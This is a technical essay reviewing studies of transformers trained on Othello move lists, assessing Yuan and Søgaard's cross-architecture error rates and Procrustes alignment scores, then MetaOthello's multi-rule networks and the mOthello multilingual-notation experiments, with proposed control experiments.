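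They also infer that the architecture has no significant effect on learning Othello, a stronger claim that the experiment is poorly suited to test. The families differ in size and in many details besides the encoder, BART barely uses its encoder, and a real difference may not show up in single runs. The ranking is also unstable. Non-pretrained Flan-T5 had the lowest error rate of the seven with 20,000 games, the highest with 200,000 and the lowest again with 2 million.

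Flan-T5 is T5 with further training to follow instructions. That training changes only the weights, so without pretrained weights the two families have almost the same design. Yet with 2,000 synthetic games, the non-pretrained T5 had an error rate of 65.8% and the non-pretrained Flan-T5 had 35.6%. The gap must come from a difference in size, small design changes, or chance differences between runs. An equally large gap between, say, GPT-2 and BART therefore needn't have anything to do with encoders.

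The claim that larger models learn Othello better has more direct support. Yuan and Søgaard trained small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, T5 and Flan-T5 from scratch on 20,000 games. The error rate fell as size increased in all three families, and the improvement was larger on synthetic games. This is their cleanest comparison because most of the design stays constant within a family, but it still seems to rely on one run per size.

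The pattern doesn't hold between families. With the same 20,000 synthetic games, non-pretrained GPT-2 had an error rate of 26.8%, lower than Mistral (34.4%), LLaMA-2 (35.4%) and Qwen2.5 (37.8%). With 200,000 games, GPT-2 had the lowest error rate of any model. Yuan and Søgaard nonetheless write that larger models such as Mistral and Flan-T5 are clearly superior. If they trained only an adapter for Mistral and LLaMA-2, the full size of those models is also a poor guide to how much they could learn. And a model doesn't need to be large to play legally, because Othello-GPT has an error rate of 0.01% with a fraction of the parameters of any of these models.

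### Whether learning language helps

Pretraining usually made the results worse, even though a pretrained model has already learned to track information across a long text. The pretrained version had the higher error rate in 24 of 28 comparisons on synthetic games and 14 of 21 on championship games. These counts leave out the full synthetic set, where the one-move test can't separate the models. With 2,000 synthetic games, pretraining raised the error rate from 49.2% to 74.4% for GPT-2 and from 35.6% to 70.3% for Flan-T5.

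Yuan and Søgaard also trained GPT-2, BART and Flan-T5 on more closely spaced dataset sizes, from 2,000 to 32,000 synthetic games. The non-pretrained versions improved quickly up to about 12,000 games and more slowly after that, while the pretrained versions needed more games to reach similar error rates. Yuan and Søgaard suggest that knowledge of language biases a model or distracts it from the rules. The default training settings are another possible cause, because a learning rate that suits random weights can work badly for weights that already encode something else. Ruling this out would require tuning the settings for both versions.

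Mistral seems to be the exception. With 2,000 synthetic games, its error rate was 48.2% without pretraining and 33.8% with it. LoRA doesn't explain this, because LLaMA-2 also used it and its error rate rose with pretraining, from 57.1% to 74.6%. On the two-move test with the same 2,000 games, pretrained Mistral did worse, with an error rate of 80.3% compared with 71.2% without pretraining. A model that had learned more about the game should do better on both tests.

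Some models got worse with more data. Pretrained Flan-T5's error rate rose from 25.4% with 20,000 training games to 45.0% with 200,000, then fell to 8.7% with 2 million. Non-pretrained BART's error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.3% between 200,000 and 2 million games. The choice of test games can't explain a jump as large as Flan-T5's, because the 10,000 test games contain hundreds of thousands of positions. Flan-T5 trained on 200,000 games also did unusually badly in the two-move test, with an error rate of 79.7%, compared with 42.3% to 64.0% for the other pretrained models. So the training run probably went wrong, perhaps because of an unlucky seed or an unsuitable learning rate.

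If one run can be off by 20 percentage points, many of the gaps in the table could be due to chance. Training each model at least three times on 20,000 games and at least three times on 200,000, changing only the seed, would show how much the error rate varies. The overall tendency for pretraining to hurt is more reliable than any single comparison because it appears in most families and at most dataset sizes. Mistral is an exception, but there are too few runs to explain why.

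### Equal accuracy, different boards

All the models learned to choose legal moves, with error rates below 0.1%. These rates don't show whether the models learned equally good representations of the board.

Part of the problem is that the test is too easy to distinguish between good models. An error rate "below 0.1%" could be 0.09% or 0.01%, a ninefold difference. Even identical error rates would be little evidence that two models represent the board equally well, since the one-layer GPT that Hazineh and colleagues trained usually played legal moves but probably had only a rough representation of the board.

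The error rate also does not measure how well a model represents the squares that Rofin and colleagues call useless, which make no difference to the next move. Two models could have the same error rate even if one represents these squares accurately, because it will need them later in the game, and the other represents them badly.

Two models may represent every square correctly but in different forms. One might store discs as mine or yours, and another as black or white with a separate signal for whose turn it is. Either form is enough to find the legal moves.

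Comparing the boards therefore requires looking inside the models. Yuan and Søgaard aligned the models' activations with one another and report high similarity. They chose not to train probes for individual squares, because a probe can pick up accidental correlations and doesn't show how a model arranges its information overall. This is a reasonable argument against relying on probes alone, but without them there is no figure for how many of the 64 squares can be read correctly from GPT-2, Mistral or any of the other five models.

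## Whether the seven families' internal representations line up

For seven pairs of models, Yuan and Søgaard looked for a rotation that maps one model's activations onto the other's, then measured how similar the two sets of vectors were after the rotation. They report scores from 69.2% to 97.2% and conclude that the models learned highly similar board features.

This tests universality more directly than comparing probe accuracies, but the scores have no baseline and come from models that still made many illegal moves. Two models could also score this high by sharing simpler information, such as the move number and the legal moves. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the seven families represent the board in the same way.

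### Procrustes alignment

Take n positions from Othello games and feed each one to two models. Let the columns of X be the first model's vectors and the columns of Y the second model's, in the same order. Procrustes alignment looks for the matrix

W* = argmin ‖WX − Y‖, subject to WᵀW = I

The condition WᵀW = I limits W to rotations and reflections. W can therefore change the directions of the first model's vectors, but not their lengths or the angles between them.

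*Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) gives the exact solution. The singular value decomposition of YXᵀ is UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations (or reflections) and Σ only stretches. Dropping Σ gives W* = UVᵀ.

For example, suppose two models have a width of only 2 and produce these vectors for three positions:

| Position | First model | Second model | Raw cosine | First model after a quarter turn | Aligned cosine |
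| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 1 |

Each vector is at right angles to its counterpart in the other model, so the raw similarity is 0. But the three positions have the same arrangement in both models, so rotating one model's vectors by a quarter turn raises the similarity to 1.

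Scores between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret. Suppose the first model gives two positions the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the second gives both positions the vector (0, 1). The best rotation places the first model's vectors 45° to either side of (0, 1), so each has a cosine of 0.71 with its partner. An aligned similarity of 71% is therefore possible even when one model gives identical vectors to two positions that the other represents with orthogonal vectors.

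### Two procedures from word translation

Conneau and colleagues developed these methods to translate words. Word vectors learned from English text and those learned from Italian text form similar shapes, so rotating one set onto the other places many words near their translations. Yuan and Søgaard treat each Othello model as a language and each position in a game as a word. They used MUSE, Facebook Research's software library for the translation work.

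Their supervised procedure starts from known pairs. They chose 1,000 games at random from the validation set and paired the two models' vectors for the same step of the same game. A game has up to 60 steps, so this gives tens of thousands of pairs. After a first Procrustes alignment, the program makes new pairs from the vectors in the two models that now lie closest together, then aligns again. From the second round on, even the supervised procedure may therefore pair vectors from different positions.

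The unsupervised procedure has no pairs to begin with:

1. A small network, the discriminator, learns to tell the first model's mapped vectors Wx from the second model's vectors y.
2. Training adjusts W to make the discriminator fail, so that the two clouds of vectors come to overlap. The two steps alternate.
3. The program pairs vectors that are each other's nearest neighbours across the two models.
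4. It runs Procrustes alignment on these pairs, and can repeat steps 3 and 4.

To find neighbours, Conneau and colleagues adjust the cosine for crowding:

CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

Here r is a vector's average cosine with its nearest neighbours in the other set. Without this correction, a few vectors in dense regions would be the nearest neighbour of many others.

A discriminator tests only whether the clouds overlap, not whether each vector is matched to the right partner. *Two Way Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation* (2019) warns of trivial mappings that fool the discriminator but translate badly. The later steps also need a reasonable initial mapping. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) explains that in word translation these steps rely on frequent words as anchors. It isn't obvious which Othello positions would serve as anchors.

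The symmetry of Othello's starting position adds a further difficulty. Reflecting the board along a diagonal leaves the starting discs unchanged and turns the opening move D3 into C4, and random play is as likely to produce a game as its reflection. A mapping that matched every position with its mirror image could therefore make the two clouds overlap closely and still get almost every pair wrong.

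### Models of different widths

Procrustes alignment uses a rotation, which requires both sets of vectors to have the same number of dimensions. The smallest GPT-2's vectors have 768 dimensions and Mistral's have 4,096, so the method can't map one directly onto the other. Yuan and Søgaard aligned GPT-2 and BART with Mistral but don't explain how they handled this difference.

Their formula for the mapping doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't require the matrix W to be a rotation. It also gives W one row and one column for each step of the game, which would mix vectors from different steps instead of rotating the space of activations. That size is probably a slip in the notation, since in the word-translation version the vectors have 300 numbers and W is 300 by 300.

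The usual remedy is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which the vectors vary most. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2023), an earlier alignment study with Søgaard as senior author, used PCA to reduce the wider space to the width of the narrower one. This lost little of the variation for most models but some for a few. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) takes the same approach.

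If Yuan and Søgaard also used PCA, it could have affected what the scores measure. The move number changes at every step and may account for much of the variation in the vectors, while which player's disc is on A1 probably accounts for very little. Cutting Mistral's vectors from 4,096 numbers to 768 could therefore keep the information about the move number and lose some of the information about A1.

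One way to avoid the problem is to compare distances within each model. The 2026 study also does this, using 108 sentences. It computes the cosine between the representations of every pair of sentences in one model, does the same in another model, and compares the two tables. This requires no mapping between the models, so their widths don't matter. Othello positions would work just as well as sentences.

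### The seven scores

All the vectors come from the last layer of the decoder, in non-pretrained models that had seen 20,000 games. These are the average cosine similarities after alignment, in percent:

| Pair | Supervised, championship | Supervised, synthetic | Unsupervised, championship | Unsupervised, synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 and BART | 81.4 | 93.1 | 80.3 | 91.3 |
| GPT-2 and T5 | 83.0 | 85.0 | 76.4 | 80.1 |
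| BART and T5 | 69.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 81.1 |
| GPT-2 and Mistral | 90.3 | 77.2 | 80.3 | 82.6 |
| BART and Mistral | 88.0 | 79.1 | 96.1 | 97.2 |
| LLaMA-2 and Mistral | 80.1 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 | 84.2 | 80.1 | 81.3 | 84.9 |

The table covers seven of the 21 possible pairs of families and leaves out Flan-T5. The average is close to 82% in the first three columns and 84% in the last.

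Yuan and Søgaard emphasize the 93.1% score for the pair GPT-2 and BART, because one is a decoder-only model and the other an encoder-decoder. But BART barely uses its encoder here, so the two models differ less than those labels suggest. LLaMA-2 and Mistral, two decoder-only models of similar size and design, have the lowest scores of any pair on synthetic games under both procedures. A shared board representation does not readily explain why BART and Mistral are nearly identical while LLaMA-2 and Mistral are furthest apart.

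In 5 of the 14 comparisons, the unsupervised score is higher than the supervised one. The largest gap is for BART and Mistral on synthetic games, where the unsupervised score is 97.2% and the supervised score is 79.1%. This shouldn't happen if both scores measure the same thing. When all vectors have the same length, minimizing ‖WX − Y‖ is equivalent to maximizing the average cosine, so no other rotation can give a higher average cosine than the Procrustes solution on the pairs it was fitted to. With tens of thousands of pairs, new positions from similar games should give almost the same result.

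Unsupervised methods can beat supervised ones in word translation. Conneau and colleagues reached 66.2% accuracy from English to Italian without a dictionary, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier method that used one. But dictionaries are small and imperfect, whereas in Othello we know for certain which two vectors belong to the same position.

The way the program picks pairs could explain the gap. By default, Facebook Research's library checks an unsupervised mapping by averaging the cosine similarity over pairs it chose because they lie close together. Conneau and colleagues use this average to decide when to stop training, and they test the translations separately against real dictionaries. Yuan and Søgaard report an average over the test set without specifying how they paired the vectors. In their outline of both procedures, they compute the similarity after replacing the vectors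 with the best-aligned pairs. If they scored those pairs, a high number shows only that every vector has some close neighbour in the other model, possibly from a different position.

Other causes are possible. The vectors may differ in length, in which case the longest ones dominate the alignment, or the later rounds of the supervised procedure may have drifted away from the true pairs. Recomputing every score on the true pairs would show which explanation is correct.

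### The 99% in the abstract

The abstract reports that all the models "achieve up to 99% accuracy in unsupervised grounding", but no alignment score matches this figure. The alignment scores are cosine similarities, not accuracies, and the highest is 97.2%, with most far lower. The quoted sentence also appears in the version of the abstract on the workshop page for Yuan and Søgaard's poster and in a later bibliographic record.

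The 99% figure probably refers to legal moves, because the paper's conclusion calls the models' next-move predictions almost perfect and the abstract lists high similarity as a separate result. If so, "grounding" means playing legally after training on move lists alone, and the 99% isn't evidence about whether the models' board representations agree.

### Comparing layers and neighbouring squares

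Yuan and Søgaard also compared each of the 12 decoder layers in the smallest GPT-2 with each of the 12 in the base-size Flan-T5, using models trained on 20,000 synthetic games. Similarity was highest between layers at about the same depth, especially in the second half of the networks, and the two last layers were very similar. They take this as a sign that both models progress from simple board states to more complex strategies.

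Random games contain no strategy, so the last part of this reading can't be right for these models. A simpler explanation is that both models end with the same task, so they should need increasingly similar information as they approach the last layer. The scale of the comparison runs from about 0.5 to 0.9, and even layers at very different depths seem to have a similarity of around 0.5, so a good part of each score may not depend on what a particular layer computes.

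In another test, the vectors for the 60 steps of one random game were reduced to a few dimensions and plotted for several models. The plots look alike, but any model whose vectors change gradually during a game would produce a similar path, whether or not it tracked the discs.

Finally, for a given position, Yuan and Søgaard took the square with the highest predicted probability and marked the three squares with the most similar vectors. In the examples they discuss, the most similar square is next to the predicted one. They conclude that the models capture spatial relationships between squares.

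They illustrate this with individual positions and don't count how often it happens. A square away from the edges and the centre has 8 neighbours among the 59 other playable squares, so one random pick would be a neighbour about 14% of the time, and three random picks would include at least one neighbour about 36% of the time. A count over all 60 squares would show whether the models do better than chance.

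The seven families' internal representations may well line up, but they could do so without representing the discs. Neighbouring squares tend to become legal at similar points in a game, and a model that learns which moves occur in similar contexts will give them similar vectors, just as word vectors are similar for words that occur in similar contexts. A model can learn from this that D3 is next to E3, which is a fact about the board's layout and is the same in every game, not a fact about the board state.

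### What two models can share without sharing a board

The models in the alignment test were far from the best that Yuan and Søgaard trained. After training on 20,000 synthetic games, the seven families had error rates of 23.7% to 37.8%, much worse than Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer GPT. These models had learned something about Othello, but they are unlikely to represent the board accurately. Any explanation for high similarity between them must therefore also apply to models that often misjudge which moves are legal.

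The alignment could have several simpler causes. Both models in a pair receive the same list of moves, so both can easily encode the move number, the latest move and which squares are occupied without working out any flips. Both also have to prepare similar predictions in their last layer, which favors encoding which moves are likely to be legal. If the models encode all this information in similar proportions, a rotation can line up much of their activations even if they make different errors about who owns each disc.

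Even information that doesn't depend on the game at all can raise the score. Suppose every vector in each model is the sum of a fixed part of length 2, which is the same for all positions, and a part of length 1 at right angles to it, which varies with the position. A rotation can line up the two fixed parts. If the varying parts are completely unrelated, the cosine between two partners is still

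(2 × 2) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8

which is close to the average in the table. Subtracting each model's average vector before aligning removes the fixed part. Facebook Research offers this as an option and recommends it for some pairs of languages, but Yuan and Søgaard don't mention using it.

A real similarity of 80% would also allow large differences between the representations. When two vectors have a cosine of 0.8, only 64% of the squared length of one lies along the other, and the board could be part of the remaining 36%. A low score wouldn't prove that two models represent the board differently either, because their board representations might match while everything else differs.

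Yuan and Søgaard report no scores for untrained models, no board probes and no interventions, but other writers have used the study as evidence about board representations. The Decoder's *New Othello experiment supports the world model hypothesis for large language models* reports that the models form strikingly similar representations of the board, and doesn't mention the lack of scores for untrained models. *MetaOthello* cites the study as showing that the original finding holds across architectures, but that finding rests on probes and interventions, which the study didn't repeat.

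### Why align models at all

Alignment still has two advantages over probes. The rotation is fitted without the board state, so it can't compute part of the answer itself, as a nonlinear probe can. Alignment also doesn't depend on the researcher choosing the right labels.

Alignment also compares the whole arrangement of the vectors, which probe accuracies can't show. Any test of whether models share the geometry of a board representation needs such a comparison.

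The unsupervised procedure could be especially convincing. If a program correctly matched most positions between two models without being given any pairs, the two sets of vectors would have to be very similar in shape. Yuan and Søgaard would need to report how often the matches are correct, the measure used in word translation research.

The Platonic representation hypothesis also gives a broader reason to expect agreement. *MetaOthello* describes it as the conjecture that diverse training drives models towards representations with the same geometry. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues think their results support a similar idea, because larger language models had representations more like those of vision models. If something similar holds for Othello, models' representations should become more alike as the models get better at the game. Yuan and Søgaard could test this by also aligning the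 models they trained on other numbers of games, since results from one number of games can't show a trend.

### Controls that would settle it

The easiest control is to align untrained models with the same architectures on the same games. Any similarity between them comes from the input and the alignment method. Aligning two copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds would give an upper reference point, since two families are unlikely to agree more than two runs of the same model.

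Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues used a much stricter alignment test. They fitted the rotation on 70% of their image-name pairs and tested it on the rest, over five random splits. For each held-out image, they checked whether a correct name was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates. The best model pairs succeeded about 64% of the time. Random guessing reached 0.15%, an alignment based only on word length and frequency reached 0.61%, and an alignment between shuffled vectors reached 0.11%. Chance, word length and word frequency therefore can't account for the result.

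In Othello, an equivalent for length and frequency would be a short vector that records the move number, the latest move, the occupied squares and the legal moves. If a model aligns with this vector as well as it aligns with another model, the board adds nothing to the score. Shuffled pairs would also be a useful comparison, because an alignment can look good by chance when it has few vectors to fit. *MetaOthello* found a similarity of about 0.68 between randomly shuffled probe directions after alignment. That figure doesn't apply to tens of thousands of positions, which are much harder to fit by chance, but it shows why a raw percentage needs a baseline.

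A retrieval test would be even stricter. After one model's vector for a position is mapped into the other model's space, it should be closest to the other model's vector for the same position. The other candidates should have the same move number, latest move and legal moves, and differ only in who owns some of the discs. Two models that passed this test would have to share information about the board beyond those three facts.

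Researchers could also remove the board information from the representations and see what remains, using the method in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. A probe on the fifth layer of the original network classified the squares with 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 test games. Once the two directions that separate a square's three possible labels were deleted, a newly trained probe reached only 33%, which is chance for three labels, so that layer has no second linear copy of the board.

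For two models, the method would delete the directions that encode mine versus yours on all 64 squares, keep the information about which squares are occupied, and align what is left. If the similarity hardly changed, the board had contributed little to it. Deleting the same number of random directions would show how much of any drop comes from having fewer dimensions. Aligning only the board directions instead would test the claim about shared geometry most directly.

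None of these controls shows that the models use the shared information. *MetaOthello* points out that models with similar representations may not use them in the same way. To test this, researchers could take the direction for "D4 is mine" from GPT-2, rotate it into Mistral's coordinates, add it to Mistral's activations and count the errors in the predicted moves. The test should use the middle layers of fully trained models, where edits to the board representation have worked best. If the rotated direction worked nearly as well as one from Mistral's own probe, the two models would share a board representation that Mistral uses to choose its moves.

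## One model trained on several rule sets or vocabularies

Two projects trained a single GPT on several versions of Othello at once and compared its board representations across versions. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato changed the rules or the tokens that name the squares. Hua and colleagues changed only the tokens. Because the same network processes every version, researchers can compare the board representations in the same coordinates before trying any rotation. Both projects also tested whether the network uses its board representation.

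### Four games on the same board

Chawla and colleagues define a game by its starting board, its rule for which moves are legal, and its rule for what a move does to the board. They use four games:

| Game | Starting board | Legal moves | Effect of a move | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classic | standard | must outflank a disc | flips all outflanked discs | standard |
| NoMidFlip | standard | must outflank a disc | flips only the two end discs of each outflanked line | standard |
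| DelFlank | discs spread out | any square next to one of the player's own discs | removes outflanked discs | standard |
| Iago | standard | must outflank a disc | flips all outflanked discs | scrambled |

Suppose black has a disc on A3, white has discs on B3, C3 and D3, and black plays E3. In Classic, all three white discs turn black. In NoMidFlip, B3 and D3 turn black but C3 stays white. In DelFlank, all three squares become empty. Classic and NoMidFlip differ only when a line has at least three outflanked discs, so their boards often stay identical for many moves. DelFlank games can last well over 60 moves because squares become free again, so Chawla and colleagues cut every game off at 60 moves.

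The data page for *MetaOthello* describes Iago's tokens as a fixed permutation of Classic's, so the token for D3 in Classic stands for some other square in Iago. The paper calls the two vocabularies disjoint at one point, but every network uses the same 66 tokens (64 squares, a forfeited turn and padding). In a network trained on both games, the square a token refers to therefore depends on context. The first move is probably enough to show which naming applies in most games, because each naming has only four possible opening tokens.

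### Training and scoring

Chawla and colleagues trained one network on each variant of the game, using 20 million random games per network. They trained four more on pairs of variants, with 20 million games of each variant: Classic with each of the other three, and NoMidFlip with DelFlank. All the networks have the same design as the original network and went through their training data 250 times.

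Some of these games offer more legal moves than others, which makes it easier to pick a legal one by luck. Chawla and colleagues therefore score the whole prediction instead of the top move:

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

P is the correct distribution over next moves, Q is the network's prediction, and U gives every token the same probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. A perfect network has an α of 1, uniform guessing gives 0, and a network that assigns high probability to the wrong moves has a negative α.

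For example, suppose 10 of 64 moves are legal and a network spreads 99% of its probability evenly over them. Then D(P‖Q) is ln(1/0.99), or 0.010, and D(P‖U) is ln(64/10), or 1.86, which gives an α of 0.995. The network still puts 1% of its probability on illegal moves, so one can't compare α directly with a legal-move error rate.

| Game | α, trained on this game alone | α, trained on two games |
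| --- | --- | --- |
| Classic | 0.995 | 0.991 to 0.992 |
| NoMidFlip | 0.988 | 0.983 to 0.984 |
| DelFlank | 0.997 | 0.995 to 0.996 |
| Iago | 0.994 | 0.991 |

Learning a second game lowered a network's performance by at most half a percentage point, mostly in the second half of a game. Linear probes could also classify board squares as mine, yours or empty in every game, though they were less accurate in early layers and in the networks trained on two games.

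### Comparing the board directions

Chawla and colleagues trained one probe per game on the same two-game network. They computed the average cosine similarity across the 192 pairs of matching probe directions, such as "C3 is mine" in Classic and "C3 is mine" in NoMidFlip. They then repeated the comparison after Procrustes alignment, fitting a separate rotation at each layer.

| Directions compared | Raw similarity | After alignment |
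| --- | --- | --- |
| Classic and NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in early and late layers | at most about 0.05 higher |
| Classic and DelFlank | about 0.67 | over 0.90 in most layers |
| Classic and Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Randomly shuffled probes | about 0.03 | about 0.68 |

The network uses nearly the same directions for Classic and NoMidFlip. For Classic and Iago, the raw similarity is what unrelated directions would produce. The network seems to represent these two boards in separate parts of its activation space, but with almost the same arrangement in each.

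A residual stream of 512 dimensions can easily hold two boards. Adding the same vector to a square's three probe directions leaves the softmax output unchanged, so each square needs only two dimensions and a full board of 64 squares needs at most 128.

In their summary for general readers, Chawla and colleagues write that the network builds one shared understanding of the board. This describes Classic and NoMidFlip well but is misleading for Iago. In the paper itself, they leave open whether the network has one representation for Classic and Iago or several with similar structure.

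### How much a rotation can match by chance

The shuffled probes have a similarity of 0.68 after alignment even though their directions no longer correspond. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 free parameters, and here it has to match only 192 pairs of vectors.

Some rotation can match every pair of directions perfectly if the angles between directions are the same in both sets. For example, if all 192 directions in each set were at right angles to one another, some rotation would match every pair, whatever the directions meant. The similarity is below 1 only because the angles in one set differ from those in the other.

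Random directions in 512 dimensions are already close to perpendicular. For two sets of 192 independent random directions, random-matrix theory gives an expected similarity after alignment of about

1 − 192 / (4 × 512) = 0.91

The shuffled probes score lower, presumably because they keep some of the structure of real probes. In real probes, the three directions for a square oppose one another, and the directions for neighbouring squares overlap. After shuffling, these relationships no longer match between the two sets, and a rotation can't make them match because it doesn't change the angles between directions.

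This makes the result for DelFlank hard to judge. Its similarity is well above 0.68, but no higher than independent random directions would reach. The right baseline should keep the relationships within each probe and break only the match between squares, for example by shuffling whole squares while still pairing "mine" with "mine". Every board probe has some contrast between its three labels, and this baseline would show how much of the similarity comes from that contrast alone. The result for Iago is stronger, at 0.98, but would also benefit from this check.

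Chawla and colleagues fitted and scored each rotation on the same 192 pairs. They argue that they need no separate test set because they are comparing learned weights rather than a model's outputs. But a rotation with this many free parameters can fit chance patterns in weights too, so the tests of how the network behaves are more convincing than the similarities.

### Editing one game's board with another game's probe

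If the network uses the same board directions for two games, directions from a probe trained on one game should also edit the network's board representation in the other. Chawla and colleagues tested this with the same kind of edit as Nanda and colleagues. To flip or erase a disc, Chawla and colleagues added a probe direction, multiplied by 5, in all eight layers at once.

Probes from the other game worked almost as well as the game's own probes, including between Classic and DelFlank. This is direct evidence that the two games share directions that affect the predicted moves, and it doesn't depend on any rotation.

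However, an edit can succeed even if its direction differs from the correct one. Pushing the activations along a direction with a cosine of 0.67 to the correct one still moves them two thirds as far in the correct direction, though it also moves them perpendicular to it. Eight strong pushes may still be enough to flip the disc. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that editing every layer may push too hard and that they did not fully tune the strength of the edits. Repeating the edits at several lower strengths would show whether the other game's probe works equally well, or whether both probes succeed only because the edits are so strong.

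### Turning Classic games into Iago games

Every Classic game has an Iago counterpart with the same moves under different tokens. Chawla and colleagues ran matching pairs through the network and fitted a single rotation Ω from the Classic activations to the Iago ones, pooling all layers and positions. To test Ω, they gave the network new Classic games, applied Ω at one layer, let the remaining layers run, and scored the predictions against the correct Iago moves.

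Without the rotation, the α for Iago moves was about −2.9, because the network assigned high probability to Classic tokens. Applying the rotation at any one of layers 1 to 7 made the network predict Iago moves almost as well, throughout the game, as when it was given real Iago games. Its input contained only Classic tokens, so the later layers must have used the rotated activations as if they came from Iago games.

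This is much stronger evidence than the similarity of 0.98. The games for fitting and testing were separate, one rotation worked at seven different layers, and a rotation that matched the vectors only superficially would not have produced the right moves. But the rotation applies to everything in the residual stream, including the latest move and the predictions for the next one, so the result doesn't show how much the board contributes. Rotating only the board directions would isolate the board's contribution.

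At layer 8, the rotation worked for the first prediction but got worse as the game went on. Chawla and colleagues explain that a change after the last layer can't affect earlier computation. That seems incomplete, because the earlier computation was for the same game and only the names of the moves needed to change. They also suggest, more plausibly, that the last layer is more specialized, so a rotation fitted to all layers together fits it poorly. Fitting a rotation to layer 8 alone would test this.

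### When the same moves lead to different boards

The network trained on Classic and NoMidFlip faces a harder problem. Many lists of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards, and nothing in the tokens indicates which game a list comes from. The best prediction is then a weighted mix of the legal moves in the two games. Since the training games are random, the weights follow from Bayes' rule:

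P(g | moves) ∝ P(g) × ∏ 1/n_k(g)

where n_k(g) is the number of legal moves that game g offered at turn k. A move that was one of 8 choices in Classic and one of 10 in NoMidFlip favours Classic slightly, by 10 to 8.

The network needs information about both boards to predict this mix, although its directions for the two games are nearly identical. Chawla and colleagues found that the directions differ most for the squares where the boards most often disagree. The frequency of disagreement explained 35% of the variation in this difference at layer 5, 73% at layer 6 and 95% at layer 8. The directions for "empty" are nearly identical because a filled square never becomes empty again in either game. So the network uses one representation for most of the board and separates the two games mainly where their boards differ.

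They also traced how the network works out which game it is seeing:

1. The feed-forward network in layer 4 responds to squares where the two games imply different discs. Its output along the direction that separates the two possibilities averages 2.16 on these squares and about 0 elsewhere. This strengthens a weak earlier signal for the game's identity about fivefold.
2. A single attention head in layer 5 passes the signal on in a form that later layers can use. Switching off this head lowered the signal by 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next most important head in the layer.
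3. The feed-forward network in layer 5 adds to the signal. Switching it off lowered the signal by 1.16.

To check that this path controls the predictions, they pushed all three parts towards one game or the other, using lists of moves that fit both. Classic's share of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games started at 0.48, rose to 0.68 when they pushed towards Classic, and fell to 0.01 when they pushed towards NoMidFlip. The same procedure on the runner-up head had no effect. The path therefore influences which rules the network follows, though pushing towards NoMidFlip worked much more completely than pushing towards Classic.

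Switching the path off had little effect on ordinary play. The probability on legal moves fell from 0.999 to 0.964, and the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.0001 to 0.0115. A change like this could easily go unnoticed in average scores, because in most positions the network can predict legal moves without information about which game it is playing.

### Why DelFlank is different

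Some move sequences are legal in both Classic and DelFlank, but random DelFlank games almost never produce them. Of the 20 million DelFlank training games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to still be legal in Classic at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one after move 12. A longer sequence that fits both games is almost certainly from Classic, so the network gains very little from also tracking the DelFlank board.

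The probes suggest that the model doesn't track the DelFlank board well on these shared lists. A probe for the DelFlank board at layer 5 labelled about 67% of squares correctly, while a probe for the Classic board reached about 99%. The DelFlank probes were accurate on ordinary DelFlank games.

The network also seems to switch between these games in earlier layers. Pushing the activations towards DelFlank had a strong effect at layers 2 and 3 but essentially none at layer 5, where the same kind of push worked for NoMidFlip. A push at layer 2 also raised the accuracy of the DelFlank probe at layer 5 from 67.1% to 77.4%, so it changed which board the network went on to compute. By contrast, pushing towards NoMidFlip changed the predicted moves but left the board almost unchanged.

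Chawla and colleagues conclude that a network tracks both boards when both games remain plausible, and commits early to one when the other is very unlikely. This fits the results, but DelFlank not only rarely overlaps with Classic but also has a different starting board and rules, which could also explain the results. Researchers could test this by adding many more of the rare shared lists to the DelFlank training data and checking whether the network then tracks both boards.

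### One game in several artificial languages

In their mOthello project, Hua and colleagues kept the rules fixed and varied how moves are written, treating each notation as a language. An Atomic language has one token per move. A Split language uses one to three tokens, with the number chosen at random for each move. A Compositional language gives the column and row separately, so D3 becomes "d" followed by "3". Each game in the training data appears in one randomly chosen language.

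The original 8-layer design was trained on 20 million synthetic games to test whether the languages share a board representation. A nonlinear probe was trained on layer 6 with games in one language, then applied unchanged to games in another. If the network represents the board the same way in both, the probe should still work. In one network trained on two languages, the probe labelled about 96.5% of squares correctly when tested on the language it was trained on.

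By default, no two languages share a token. Hua and colleagues also tried giving two languages a few tokens in common that mean the same in both, which they call anchor tokens. These are the accuracies across languages, averaged over three seeds:

| Languages | No anchors | 1 anchor | 2 anchors | 4 anchors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two Atomic | 53% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Atomic and Split | 47% | 47% | 73% | 97% |
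| Atomic and Compositional | 51% | 59% | 67% | 97% |

Labelling every square "empty" would be right about 46% of the time, averaged over a full game, so the probes barely carried over without anchors. Four shared tokens out of 64 were enough for them to work almost perfectly for every pair of languages.

Edits to the board representation showed the same pattern. In a network whose languages were aligned, edits with a probe from the other language left 0.20 errors per case, compared with 0.19 for a probe from the same language. In a network whose languages were not aligned, the figures were 2.75 and 0.28. Li and colleagues had measured 2.68 errors with no edit, so the other language's probe did not help in the unaligned network.

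Anchors can also work indirectly. In a network trained on three languages, the first shared two tokens with the second and two others with the third. The second and third shared no tokens, but a probe trained on one still had 90% accuracy on the other.

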